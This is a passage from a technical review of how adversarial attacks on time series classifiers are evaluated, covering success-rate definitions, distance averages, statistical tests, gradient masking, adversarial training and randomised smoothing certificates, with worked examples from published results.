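Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 test series correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 50 of those 80. Of the 20 series it already had wrong, the attack accidentally corrects 2, moves 5 from one wrong label to another and leaves the other 13 labels unchanged. The classifier now gets 80 − 50 + 2 = 32 series right.

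| Measure | Calculation | Result | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy | 32/100 | 32% | Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, *GENADA* |
| Absolute accuracy drop | 80% − 32% | 48 points | Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, Kroll |
| Relative accuracy drop | 48/80 | 60% | Kroll |
| Success: the prediction changed | (50 + 2 + 5)/100 | 57% | *GENADA*, Kocal and colleagues |
| Success: the result is wrong | (50 + 18)/100 | 68% | Gu and colleagues, *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* |
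| Success: a correct series became wrong | 50/80 | 62.5% | Han, Hu and colleagues, on electrocardiograms |

Counting changed predictions requires no true labels, which suits an attacker who doesn't have them, but it treats the two accidental corrections as successes. The SGM paper also counts this way. Counting wrong results includes the classifier's own mistakes, so an attack that did nothing would score 20% here. The last measure excludes those mistakes.

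*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* also attacks only correctly classified series, but counts an attack as successful only if the classifier outputs a wrong label chosen at random beforehand. If 30 of the 50 broken series ended up with the chosen label, the rate would be 37.5% instead of 62.5%. With two classes there is only one wrong label to choose, so the two rates are the same.

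The figures are easier to convert if the attack skips series the classifier already gets wrong. Adversarial accuracy in the example would then be 30%, and the relative drop would be 50/80 = 62.5%, the same as the last success rate. In general, if clean accuracy is a and the success rate on correctly classified series is s, adversarial accuracy is a·(1 − s).

*GENADA* also reports 1 minus the F1 score, as Sokerin and colleagues do. On unbalanced data, this figure depends on which class counts as positive. Suppose 90 of 100 series belong to one class and the attacked classifier assigns every series to that class. Its accuracy is 90%, but 1 − F1 is about 5% if the larger class is positive and 100% if the smaller class is.

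Kroll prefers accuracy drops for comparing models, and uses the relative drop for the statistical comparison because the three models start from different accuracies. This is reasonable as long as the clean accuracies are reported too, because a useless classifier that gives every series the same label has a drop of zero under any attack.

### The same attack, 28 points or 100%

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues published the accuracy of their 2019 ResNet on each of the 85 datasets, before and after the attacks. Herring, a two-class dataset with 64 test series, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. BIM lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 35.9%, a drop of 28 points that left 64% of predictions wrong. The two accuracies add up to exactly 100%, so the attack probably flipped every prediction, right and wrong alike. In that case, the share of labels changed would be 100%.

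The same sum appears on six other two-class datasets: BeetleFly, Ham, MiddlePhalanxOutlineCorrect, Strawberry, Wine and Yoga. On Strawberry it makes little difference, because the network was 96.2% accurate to begin with. On Wine, which started at 61.1%, the drop is only 22 points. (For Ham, the table gives 20.0% after BIM and 21.0% after FGSM, so the 21% reported elsewhere for BIM seems to belong to FGSM.)

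The opposite problem occurs on DiatomSizeReduction, where FGSM raised accuracy from 30.1% to 46.7%, a relative drop of −55%. An average of relative drops over the archive includes that negative value, even though the attack must have changed at least a sixth of the predicted labels.

The definition of success may also explain much of the 20-point gap between the two SWAP results for InceptionTime on 128 datasets. *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, which reports the higher result, counts every wrong classification as a success, and Han measured an error rate of 17.7% on these datasets without any attack. If the 2023 figure of 53.4% is a share of the correctly classified series, the total share of wrong classifications is 0.534 × 82.3% + 17.7% = 61.6%. If it is the share of all series whose predicted label changed, and all of those had been classified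 correctly, the total is 71.1%. The difference in counting could therefore account for up to 18 of the 20 points, provided the 2023 study did use a different definition.

Some disagreements arise simply because a writer attributes a result to the wrong attack. Kroll writes that FGSM can reduce accuracy on electrocardiograms from 96% to 4%. These figures match the ECGFiveDays dataset in the published table, but it was BIM that reduced accuracy from 96.2% to 3.9%. FGSM reduced it to 30.2%.

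### Average distance over the successes

Many papers put a second figure beside the success rate, the mean L2 distance of the successful adversarial examples from their originals. A smaller distance looks like a better attack. But a failed attack has no such distance, so each attack's average covers a different set of series. Here are two attacks on the same four series:

| Series | Attack A | Attack B |
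|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | fails | 0.9 |
| 4 | fails | 1.1 |
| Mean over successes | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Attack B never needs a larger change than attack A, and it also fools the classifier on the two difficult series. Its mean distance is more than twice attack A's because it includes those two successes.

This could be what happened to the MACNN network in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*. Plain SWAP succeeded on 58.0% of series at a mean distance of 0.831, while SWAP with a size penalty succeeded on 40.2% at 0.262. The penalty seems to cut the distance by two-thirds. Suppose, though, that plain SWAP fooled the network on the same 40.2% at the same mean distance of 0.262, and on another 17.8% besides. Those extra series would need a mean distance of

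(0.580 × 0.831 − 0.402 × 0.262)/0.178 ≈ 2.1

to produce the published average. The penalty would then have achieved nothing except to give up on the hard cases. The averages can't distinguish this from a real reduction in size.

Comparing distances only on the series where both attacks succeed removes the problem. In the small example, this gives 0.25 for attack A and 0.20 for attack B. Another option is to take the median distance over all attacked series, counting each failure as an infinite distance. Attack B's median is then 0.55, while attack A has no finite median because it fails on half the series.

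The comparison is harder still when the attacks start from different series. The TSFool attack by Wang and colleagues produces a batch of adversarial versions of each series it selects, using different random noise. The paper reports an average of 305 generated series for TSFool, including several versions of the same test series, and about 301 for most of its competitors, each from a different test series. TSFool's success rate is a share of attempts, and the attempts within a batch probably tend to succeed or fail together. The paper's perturbation ratio also differs from a plain L2 distance because it divides the size of the change by the dataset's range of values at each time step.

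### A curve instead of a point

A success rate at one ε can also hide how the classifier behaves at every other budget. For each series i, let εᵢ be the smallest budget at which the attack produces a wrong label, with εᵢ = 0 if the label was wrong already. Adversarial accuracy at any budget is then

A(ε) = the share of series with εᵢ > ε

Suppose the smallest budgets that fool one classifier on five series are 0.02, 0.04, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40, and those that fool a second classifier are 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.15. At ε = 0.05, the first classifier is 60% accurate and the second is 100% accurate. At ε = 0.1, the first is still 60% accurate, but the second has fallen to 20%. Two papers that each tested a different one of these budgets would therefore rank the classifiers in opposite orders.

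An experimenter can estimate εᵢ by bisection. If the starting range is 0 to 0.5, the first attack uses a budget of 0.25, and the second uses 0.125 if the first succeeded or 0.375 if it failed. Each attack halves the range, so ten attacks narrow it to a width of about 0.0005. Real attacks sometimes fail at a larger budget after succeeding at a smaller one, so the experimenter should keep the smallest budget that worked. This is an upper limit on the true εᵢ, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller budget.

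Gu and colleagues plotted attack success against the budget for InceptionTime and found that it rises and then levels off. They chose ε = 0.25 because the curve bends there. Attacks look strong at this budget, but it is a poor choice for comparing them, because weaker attacks can succeed almost as often as stronger ones when the budget is generous. All seven attacks in their comparison succeeded on 78% to 84% of the ECG series for this network. Differences between attacks would probably be clearer at smaller budgets, where the curve is steep.

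### Combining many datasets

The simplest summary is an average that gives every dataset equal weight. The published drops for the 2019 ResNet average 43.3 points for FGSM, in line with the paper. For BIM they average 55.9, exactly one point less than the paper's figure of 56.89, so that figure is probably a misprint. With equal weights, Coffee's 28 test series count as much as the 7,711 in ElectricDevices. FGSM's drops on these two datasets are 50.0 and 24.9 points, which average 37.5 if the datasets are weighted equally and 25.0 if every series is.

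An average is also a poor guide to a typical dataset when the results vary this much. FGSM's effect ranged from the gain of 16.6 points on DiatomSizeReduction to a loss of 94.7 on TwoLeadECG. BIM beat FGSM by 12.6 points on average, but the median difference was 10.3. Wafer, where FGSM left accuracy at 86.6% and BIM left it at 7.3%, accounts for almost one point of that average. Wang and colleagues summarise their ten datasets with a "modified mean", which usually means an average without the highest and lowest values, so their figures aren't directly comparable with ordinary averages.

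A win/draw/loss plot shows the whole spread of results by drawing each dataset as a dot, with one attack's result on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. Dots on the diagonal are draws. For the 2019 ResNet, BIM wins on 77 datasets, FGSM on 4, and 4 are draws. The distance from the diagonal matters as well as the count, because it shows how much the two results differ. For example, the dots for SGM and BIM are evenly scattered, yet each attack works on some datasets where the other doesn't.

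For BIM and FGSM, the Wilcoxon test works like this:

1. Subtract one attack's accuracy from the other's on each dataset and discard the 4 draws.
2. Rank the remaining 81 differences by size, ignoring which attack won. The ranks add up to 3,321.
3. Add up the ranks of the datasets where FGSM won. Its four wins were all by less than 3 points, so they have low ranks, and the total is 45.
4. Compare this with the total expected if neither attack were better, which is half of 3,321, or about 1,660.

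With the normal approximation, the p-value from the rounded accuracies is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. This is larger than the published 10⁻¹⁵, but it hardly weakens the conclusion. Both values are somewhat too small, because the test assumes that the datasets are independent. The archive includes three Cricket datasets and four from uWave, each group recorded from the same kind of gesture. FGSM's four wins all came from outlines of finger bones, so they may amount to a single finding.

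**Average ranks** extend the comparison to more than two methods. On each dataset the best method gets rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. Here BIM's average rank is 1.07 and FGSM's is 1.93, and these would stay the same if every one of BIM's wins had been by a tenth of a point. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks of k methods over N datasets differ more than chance would produce. If they do, the Nemenyi test gives the smallest gap that counts as significant:

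CD = q·√(k(k + 1)/(6N))

where q comes from a table and depends on k. Kroll ranks eight conditions for each model, no attack and seven attacks, over 128 datasets. At the 5% level q is 3.03, so two average ranks must differ by about 0.93. Kroll also ranks all 21 combinations of model and attack together by relative accuracy drop. A rank in such a list depends on the other 20 entries, so adding another weak attack on one model would change the ranks of the other two.

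### Test sets of 28 and 30

Coffee has 28 test series and Beef has 30, so a single series changes accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, and the decimals in published accuracies overstate their precision. For example, the ResNet's 35.7% accuracy on Coffee under BIM means it classified 10 of 28 series correctly.

The Coffee result for BIM has a 95% Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions that also works on small samples, of 21% to 54%. FGSM's 50.0%, or 14 of 28, lies inside it. Comparing the attacks series by series is a sharper test, since both were run on the same spectra. BIM fooled the network on 18 spectra and FGSM on 14. In the best case for BIM, its 18 include all of FGSM's 14, so the attacks differ on four spectra and only BIM succeeds on those. If the attacks were equally good, four differences would all favour the same attack one time in eight, so even this would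 be weak evidence that BIM is better on Coffee.

An interval of plus or minus 5 points around 50% requires about 384 test series. A study can still compare two attacks with confidence across many small datasets, for example with the Wilcoxon test, but a claim about any one of those datasets needs more data than the archive has for it. The interval accounts only for the choice of test series, so it doesn't include the variation between trained models, and a second ResNet trained on the same 28 spectra might behave quite differently.

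### What a report has to state

To compare two results, a reader needs the norm, ε and the scaling of the data, since none of these is meaningful without the others. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* uses an ε of 0.1, as Kroll does, but multiplies it by each series' range. Kroll z-normalises the series and also clips the altered values to the lowest and highest values in the test set. The clipping prevents an attacker from raising a peak that is already the highest in the test set, a limit that most other studies don't impose. *GENADA* gives its budget only as between 0.3 and 0.4, so one experiment may allow up to a third more perturbation than another.

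Clean accuracy and the definition of success are the next things to report. The raw counts are the most useful: how many series were classified correctly before the attack, how many of those the attack made wrong, how many errors it corrected, and how many it moved to another wrong label. Together with the size of the test set, these counts give all six figures in the first table, so a paper doesn't have to choose among them. A control with random changes of the same size also takes little extra work. In the tests with the TIMEX++ explainer, random signs produced the chosen label on 1.4% of series in the simulated dataset LowVar and 9.3% on ECG, compared with 84.6% and 94.6% for PGD, so noise alone explains little of PGD's success there.

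For iterative attacks, a paper should report the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts. *GENADA* gives ten steps for iterated FGSM but allows any step size from ε/10 to ε, so it is hard to tell why the attack changed only 11.3% of labels on one of the recurrent networks.

The last item is how many models each figure is based on and which random seeds were used to train them. Kroll ran each combination of attack, model and dataset once, with the same seed. On LowVar, the success rates of TSEF and PGD differ by only 0.2 points, while their published spreads are 4.2 and 3.6 points. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues released the trained weights of all 85 networks with their code, so anyone can test a new attack on the same models. This removes training variation from comparisons between attacks, but a claim about ResNets in general would still require several networks per dataset.

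## How can a robust classifier be told from a weak attack?

When an attack fails, the classifier may be robust or the attack may be weak, and the score looks the same either way. Accuracy under one attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the best attack with the same budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

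Testing a classifier with random changes to its inputs doesn't show that it is robust, because rare failures are easy to miss. If it fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack searches for failures, but it may do little better than random testing if its gradients are useless.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Gradient masking means that a model has adversarial examples but its gradients don't lead an attacker to them. Athalye and colleagues found three causes in defended image models:

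- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the model contains a step with no useful derivative or because of rounding. MiniRocket's counting step and an extremely confident softmax both have this effect.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from models that randomise the input or themselves, so each gradient belongs to a slightly different model. The attacker has to average the gradient over many random draws.
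- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very deep computations. A recurrent network on a long series is a likely case.

They then examined nine image defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on such gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. On small colour photographs, four of the seven kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack. Mądry's method of training on adversarial examples, which doesn't depend on masking, kept 47% at the same budget.

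Their paper also lists five results that suggest an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- One step beats many steps, as on *GENADA*'s LSTM for PowerCons.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, as on the plain convolutional network that Ding's group tested.
- Success stays below 100% with an unlimited budget. An attacker who may move every point of a Coffee spectrum by 4 can turn it into almost any other Coffee spectrum, so a classifier that tells them apart can't survive.
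- Random search within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

None of these identifies the cause. A badly chosen step size can make a ten-step attack weaker than a one-step attack even when the model's gradients are good, and FGSM can get worse at larger budgets because it overshoots. A model that shows none of them is not necessarily robust either, since Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not catch every case.

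### Testing the attack

One useful control is to run the same attack on a similar model without the defence. If it fails there too, the attack is probably at fault. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) describes this check, which it takes from Carlini's group.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test an attack by slightly modifying the defended network so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example. A competent attack must then succeed every time. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack in the original evaluation failed this test, while stronger attacks that broke the defences passed it. The test is not specific to images, and it would suit time series well because people can seldom judge by eye whether an attack should have worked.

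Croce and Hein's AutoAttack reduces the risk of relying on a weak attack by running four different ones. Two are versions of AutoPGD, one with cross-entropy and one with a targeted loss on the logits. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack uses random search and needs no gradients. A series counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so the combination can be stronger than its best member. For example, if one attack fools the model on series 1 to 60 out of 100 and another on series 41 to 80, together they succeed on 80%. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published image models and found lower robustness than originally reported for all but one.

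Using AutoAttack on a time series requires removing its limits on pixel values and, for two-class datasets, using the plain logit margin. Even then it is a minimum standard. Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, because researchers developed the existing attacks and their default settings against older defences. They also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out from queries, as with fresh random numbers for each prediction.

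### TS2Vec: a drop of 8% or a success rate of 51%?

TS2Vec is an encoder that learns, without labels, to represent a time step the same way in differently cropped and masked copies of a series. A separate classifier assigns labels from these representations. Kroll concluded in 2025 that TS2Vec was the most robust of three encoders trained without labels, with a relative accuracy drop of at most 8% over the 128 UCR datasets at ε = 0.1. In 2024, *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* reported success rates of 50.8% for its PGD attack and 65.1% for SWAP on a network built on TS2Vec.

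Kroll reports relative accuracy drops for all three encoders, which are useful when checking for the warning signs of a weak attack. The transfer row gives the result for the most effective of three surrogates, each trained on separate data.

| Attack | Series2Vec | TS2Vec | TS-TCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10.8% | 7.4% | 12.0% |
| BIM | 21.3% | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| PGD | 27.7% | 7.3% | 20.1% |
| PGD through a surrogate | 14.9% | 8.0% | 20.7% |
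| One universal perturbation | 29.1% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

More steps make the attack much stronger on Series2Vec, as they should, but make no difference on TS2Vec. On TS2Vec, gradients from a surrogate also work slightly better than the encoder's own, and a single perturbation for the whole test set, computed without gradients, does almost as well as one computed for each series. Kroll takes this uniformity as support for the view that TS2Vec's representations are universal, but it would also be expected if the white-box attacks did little more than add noise. Comparing them with random changes of ±0.1 would have been a simple way to check.

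The pattern doesn't prove that the attack was weak. If a few series lie very close to a class boundary and the rest lie far away, almost any perturbation will change the predictions for those few, and none will change the others. PGD also worked on at least one dataset, ChlorineConcentration, where it lowered TS2Vec's accuracy from 75% to 43%, so the gradients can't have been useless everywhere.

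Part of the conflict with the 2024 result comes from how errors are counted. Li and colleagues count every wrong prediction, including those the model makes without an attack. TS2Vec's accuracy under Kroll's PGD was 71.1%, so counting this way raises Kroll's figure from 7.3% to 28.9%, which closes about half the gap to Li and colleagues' 50.8%. Counting could explain the rest only if their model's clean accuracy were as low as 53%, compared with 76.7% for Kroll's. They plot their clean accuracies without printing the numbers, but they report that this model became significantly more accurate when they trained it with noise or smoothing, so its clean accuracy may have been low to begin with.

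The attacks also differ:

| | Kroll | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.1 in L-infinity | not stated |
| Steps | not stated | 100 |
| Goal | away from the true label | towards a random wrong class |
| Classifier on top of the encoder | support vector machine | linear layer and softmax |

The budget probably isn't the main reason. The successful perturbations of Li and colleagues had a mean L2 norm of 1.275, which ε = 0.1 allows on any series of at least 163 points. Their choice of target probably isn't the main reason either, since aiming at a random class tends to weaken an attack.

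The classifier on top is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues send the gradient through the linear layer that makes the decision. A support vector machine normally sits outside the neural network, and Kroll doesn't explain how the loss passed through it. If the gradient came from another output layer, the attack targeted a different class boundary from the one that determined the label. The printed algorithms don't clarify this, because BIM and PGD end each step by resetting the series to x + δ without defining δ. This must be a misprint, since the iterative attacks clearly have a larger effect than FGSM on Series2Vec.

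The two encoders may also differ. Li and colleagues describe training all five of their networks the same way, using labels and a cross-entropy loss to update the whole model. If they trained TS2Vec this way too, they attacked a supervised network with TS2Vec's architecture, while Kroll attacked an encoder trained without labels.

These documents therefore leave three possible explanations besides counting: a weak attack in 2025, a different kind of training in 2024, or both. To separate them, someone could add a linear layer to Kroll's trained encoder, attack through it with the margin loss and at least 100 steps, and record the labels from both the linear layer and the support vector machine. If both fail often, the original attack was weak. If only the linear layer fails, the next step is to attack the support vector machine through its own score, which is usually a smooth function of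 the representation. If neither fails even then, the difference in training becomes the best explanation. Until this is tested, the 8% figure is a poor basis for calling TS2Vec robust because it measures the damage from only one set of attacks.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify attacked series correctly. In the form that Mądry's group popularised, it looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of

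max J(x + r, y) over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

In practice, PGD approximates the maximum loss for each batch of training series, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the perturbed series. With ten PGD steps, training needs about eleven times as many gradient computations as standard training.

SGM, the smooth attack, was tested by its designers against a version of adversarial training that takes less computation. They computed one SGM example for each training series, added these to the training set and trained InceptionTime on the enlarged set. When they ran SGM again, its success rate had fallen on 122 of the 128 UCR datasets and stayed the same on the other six. It was zero on 72 datasets.

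They concluded that adversarial training is very effective against SGM, but they tested it only with the attack used in training. A success rate of exactly zero is also suspicious, because SGM has no fixed budget. It only adds a penalty for size, ‖r‖₂, which pulls the perturbation towards zero with a constant strength of 1. The KL divergence pulls the other way. With two classes, the strength of its pull is the change in the model's probability so far, times the slope of the gap between the logits. If the model gives one class more than 99.9% probability everywhere near the original series, that probability has changed by less than 0.001, so the slope would have to exceed 1,000 for the perturbation to grow. Otherwise the perturbation shrinks to almost nothing and the label stays the same, however fragile the network is. Nobody has checked whether this happened on the 72 datasets, but rerunning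 the attack with a lower penalty or a loss on the logits would show whether it did.

A fair test would attack the retrained network with methods not used in its training. The obvious choices are PGD with a margin loss and several restarts, Carlini-Wagner with a search for its constant c, and at least one gradient-free attack. The budget should increase until every attack succeeds, and clean accuracy should be reported alongside the result.

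Other trials support adversarial training but show smaller gains. In *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, TSA-STAT still fooled networks trained on norm-based examples. Adversarial training helped in the 2026 study of CERN's crystal collimator. The attack still worked on some windows, and on more at the larger budget, which is more believable than a success rate of zero.

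### What a certificate adds

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the label. The share of series that a model labels correctly with a certificate is a lower bound on its accuracy under the best possible attack within that size. Its accuracy under an actual attack is an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, a stronger attack could lower the measured accuracy only slightly.

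Randomised smoothing can certify almost any classifier f. It adds random noise to the series many times and takes a vote:

g(x) = the label that f(x + δ) gives most often, with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Each point receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the attacker moves x by r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by r as well, but for a small r the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The vote can therefore change only so much. In the worst case, a flat boundary lies at right angles to r, and the winning label's share falls from p to

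Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖r‖₂/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label still wins if this is above one half, so it is safe for

‖r‖₂ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

*Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) credits this condition to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. With σ = 0.4, the guaranteed radius is 0.51 at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 0.5. The defender can't know p exactly, so they calculate the radius using a cautious lower estimate from the sample.

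Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, tested smoothing on six UCR datasets with 1,000 noisy copies per series. They used an older formula for the radius, with p_A and p_B as the shares of the two most common labels:

L = max over α > 1 of √( −(2σ²/α)·log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M) )

where M = (½·p_A^(1−α) + ½·p_B^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)). For σ = 0.4 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 0.41 instead of 0.51. The table shows accuracy and average radius for a single InceptionTime network, trained and tested with the same noise. The last row is the radius needed to cover every L-infinity perturbation of 0.1, which is 0.1·√T.

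| Noise σ | CBF | CricketX | ChlorineConcentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9%, 0.25 | 82.3%, 0.23 | 82.1%, 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 100.0%, 0.98 | 83.1%, 0.81 | 59.5%, 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 99.7%, 1.58 | 82.3%, 1.46 | 56.1%, 0.82 |
| 1.6 | 93.1%, 2.05 | 78.5%, 2.08 | 54.8%, 3.23 |
| Radius needed for ε = 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.73 | 1.29 |

On CricketX, the average radius exceeds the usual budget while accuracy falls by about four points, even though the noise at σ = 1.6 is larger than the signal. That is a surprisingly good result for a guarantee. ChlorineConcentration has the largest radius in the table, but this means little, because a classifier that ignored its input would have an infinite radius. At σ = 1.6, all 12 combinations of network and smoothing method score between 53.7% and 55.1% on this dataset, which suggests that they give nearly every series the same label.

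The averages can't include misclassified series as zeros, because an average of 0.23 on CricketX would then be impossible at 82.3% accuracy. They may therefore include the radii of misclassified series, within which the label is certain to stay wrong.

The radii are also too large for the stated method. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is only 0.993. The formula then gives a radius of at most 2.03σ, or 0.20 at σ = 0.1, but the reported average on CBF is 0.248. The tighter condition from Cohen's group would give a radius of up to 0.246, so the published radii are close to what a correct calculation could give on the easy series.

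Dong and colleagues mainly wanted to enlarge the radius without much extra computation. They trained one network on series with random points set to zero, then averaged its outputs over five fixed patterns of zeros, each keeping about nine-tenths of the points. On ChlorineConcentration at σ = 0.4, this raised InceptionTime's average radius from 0.24 to 0.53 and lowered accuracy by one point. Training took a fifth as long as training five separate networks. On the recurrent LSTM-FCN, the zeros usually lowered accuracy, which Dong's team attributed to the network's sensitivity to missing values.

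They also attacked the σ = 0.4 models with PGD under an L2 budget. These are the success rates for undefended networks, a single smoothed network and the five-pattern version:

| Dataset | L2 budget | Undefended | Smoothed | Five patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.25 | 98% | 55% | 24% |
| ChlorineConcentration | 1.00 | 100% | 96% | 84% |
| CricketX | 0.25 | 22% | 12% | 10% |
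| CricketX | 1.00 | 67% | 32% | 33% |

Smoothing helps in every row, but the attack may have been too weak to show how much. The smoothed classifier's vote, like the counts in MiniRocket, has no useful gradient, so a good attack has to average the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. Dong and colleagues don't describe averaging gradients this way.

Prediction also becomes slow. With 1,000 noisy copies and five patterns, classifying one series takes 5,000 passes through the network. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this the method's main weakness. Using fewer copies saves time but makes the estimate of p less certain and leaves more of the robust series without a certificate.

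The guarantee holds only for the distance used in the proof, here L2, and a small shift in timing can move a series far outside the radius. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* adapts a version of smoothing for the Wasserstein distance. This version adds noise to a plan for moving values along the series instead of to the values themselves.

### Does the most robust network depend on the attack?

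If different networks resist different attacks, a defender might want to identify the attack before choosing a network. ReLATE+, the system by Kocal and colleagues, tries to do this by looking for signs of an attack in the frequencies of the incoming series, then sorting the attack into one of two groups. The first group contains FGSM, BIM, the momentum method and AutoPGD, and the second contains DeepFool, ElasticNet and a black-box method called Boundary Attack. ReLATE+ then finds the most similar known dataset under attacks from that group, takes the three networks that resisted best there, trains them on the new data and keeps the best.

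The system recognised 40 of 42 fully attacked combinations of dataset and attack, and chose the right group 88.7% of the time. Attacks succeeded against its chosen networks 1.9 percentage points more often than against the best of the 14 designs, and 16.3 points less often than the average for a random choice.

This is weak evidence that the ranking depends on the attack. Kocal and colleagues don't report how well the system would choose without knowing the attack group, so its performance may come entirely from using a similar dataset. ReLATE+ also tries three networks while the random baseline tries one, and the best of three random networks would also beat the average. ReLATE+ appears to choose among the three using the same test data that determines the final score, which would further inflate the result.

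Direct comparisons show that the ranking of two networks can depend on the attack. In Kroll's results, Series2Vec loses less accuracy than TS-TCC under FGSM (10.8% against 12.0%) but more under PGD (27.7% against 20.1%). Li and colleagues found their TS2Vec network slightly harder to fool than MACNN with their PGD attack but seven points easier to fool with SWAP. However, FGSM and a random target class are weak choices, so some of these reversals probably come from attacks that work poorly on one of the networks.

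A white-box attacker can try several methods, so a robustness ranking should count a series as a failure if any attack in a strong set succeeds on it. For ReLATE+, that set should include an attack in which the attacker knows about the selection and shapes the perturbation to look as if it came from the other group.
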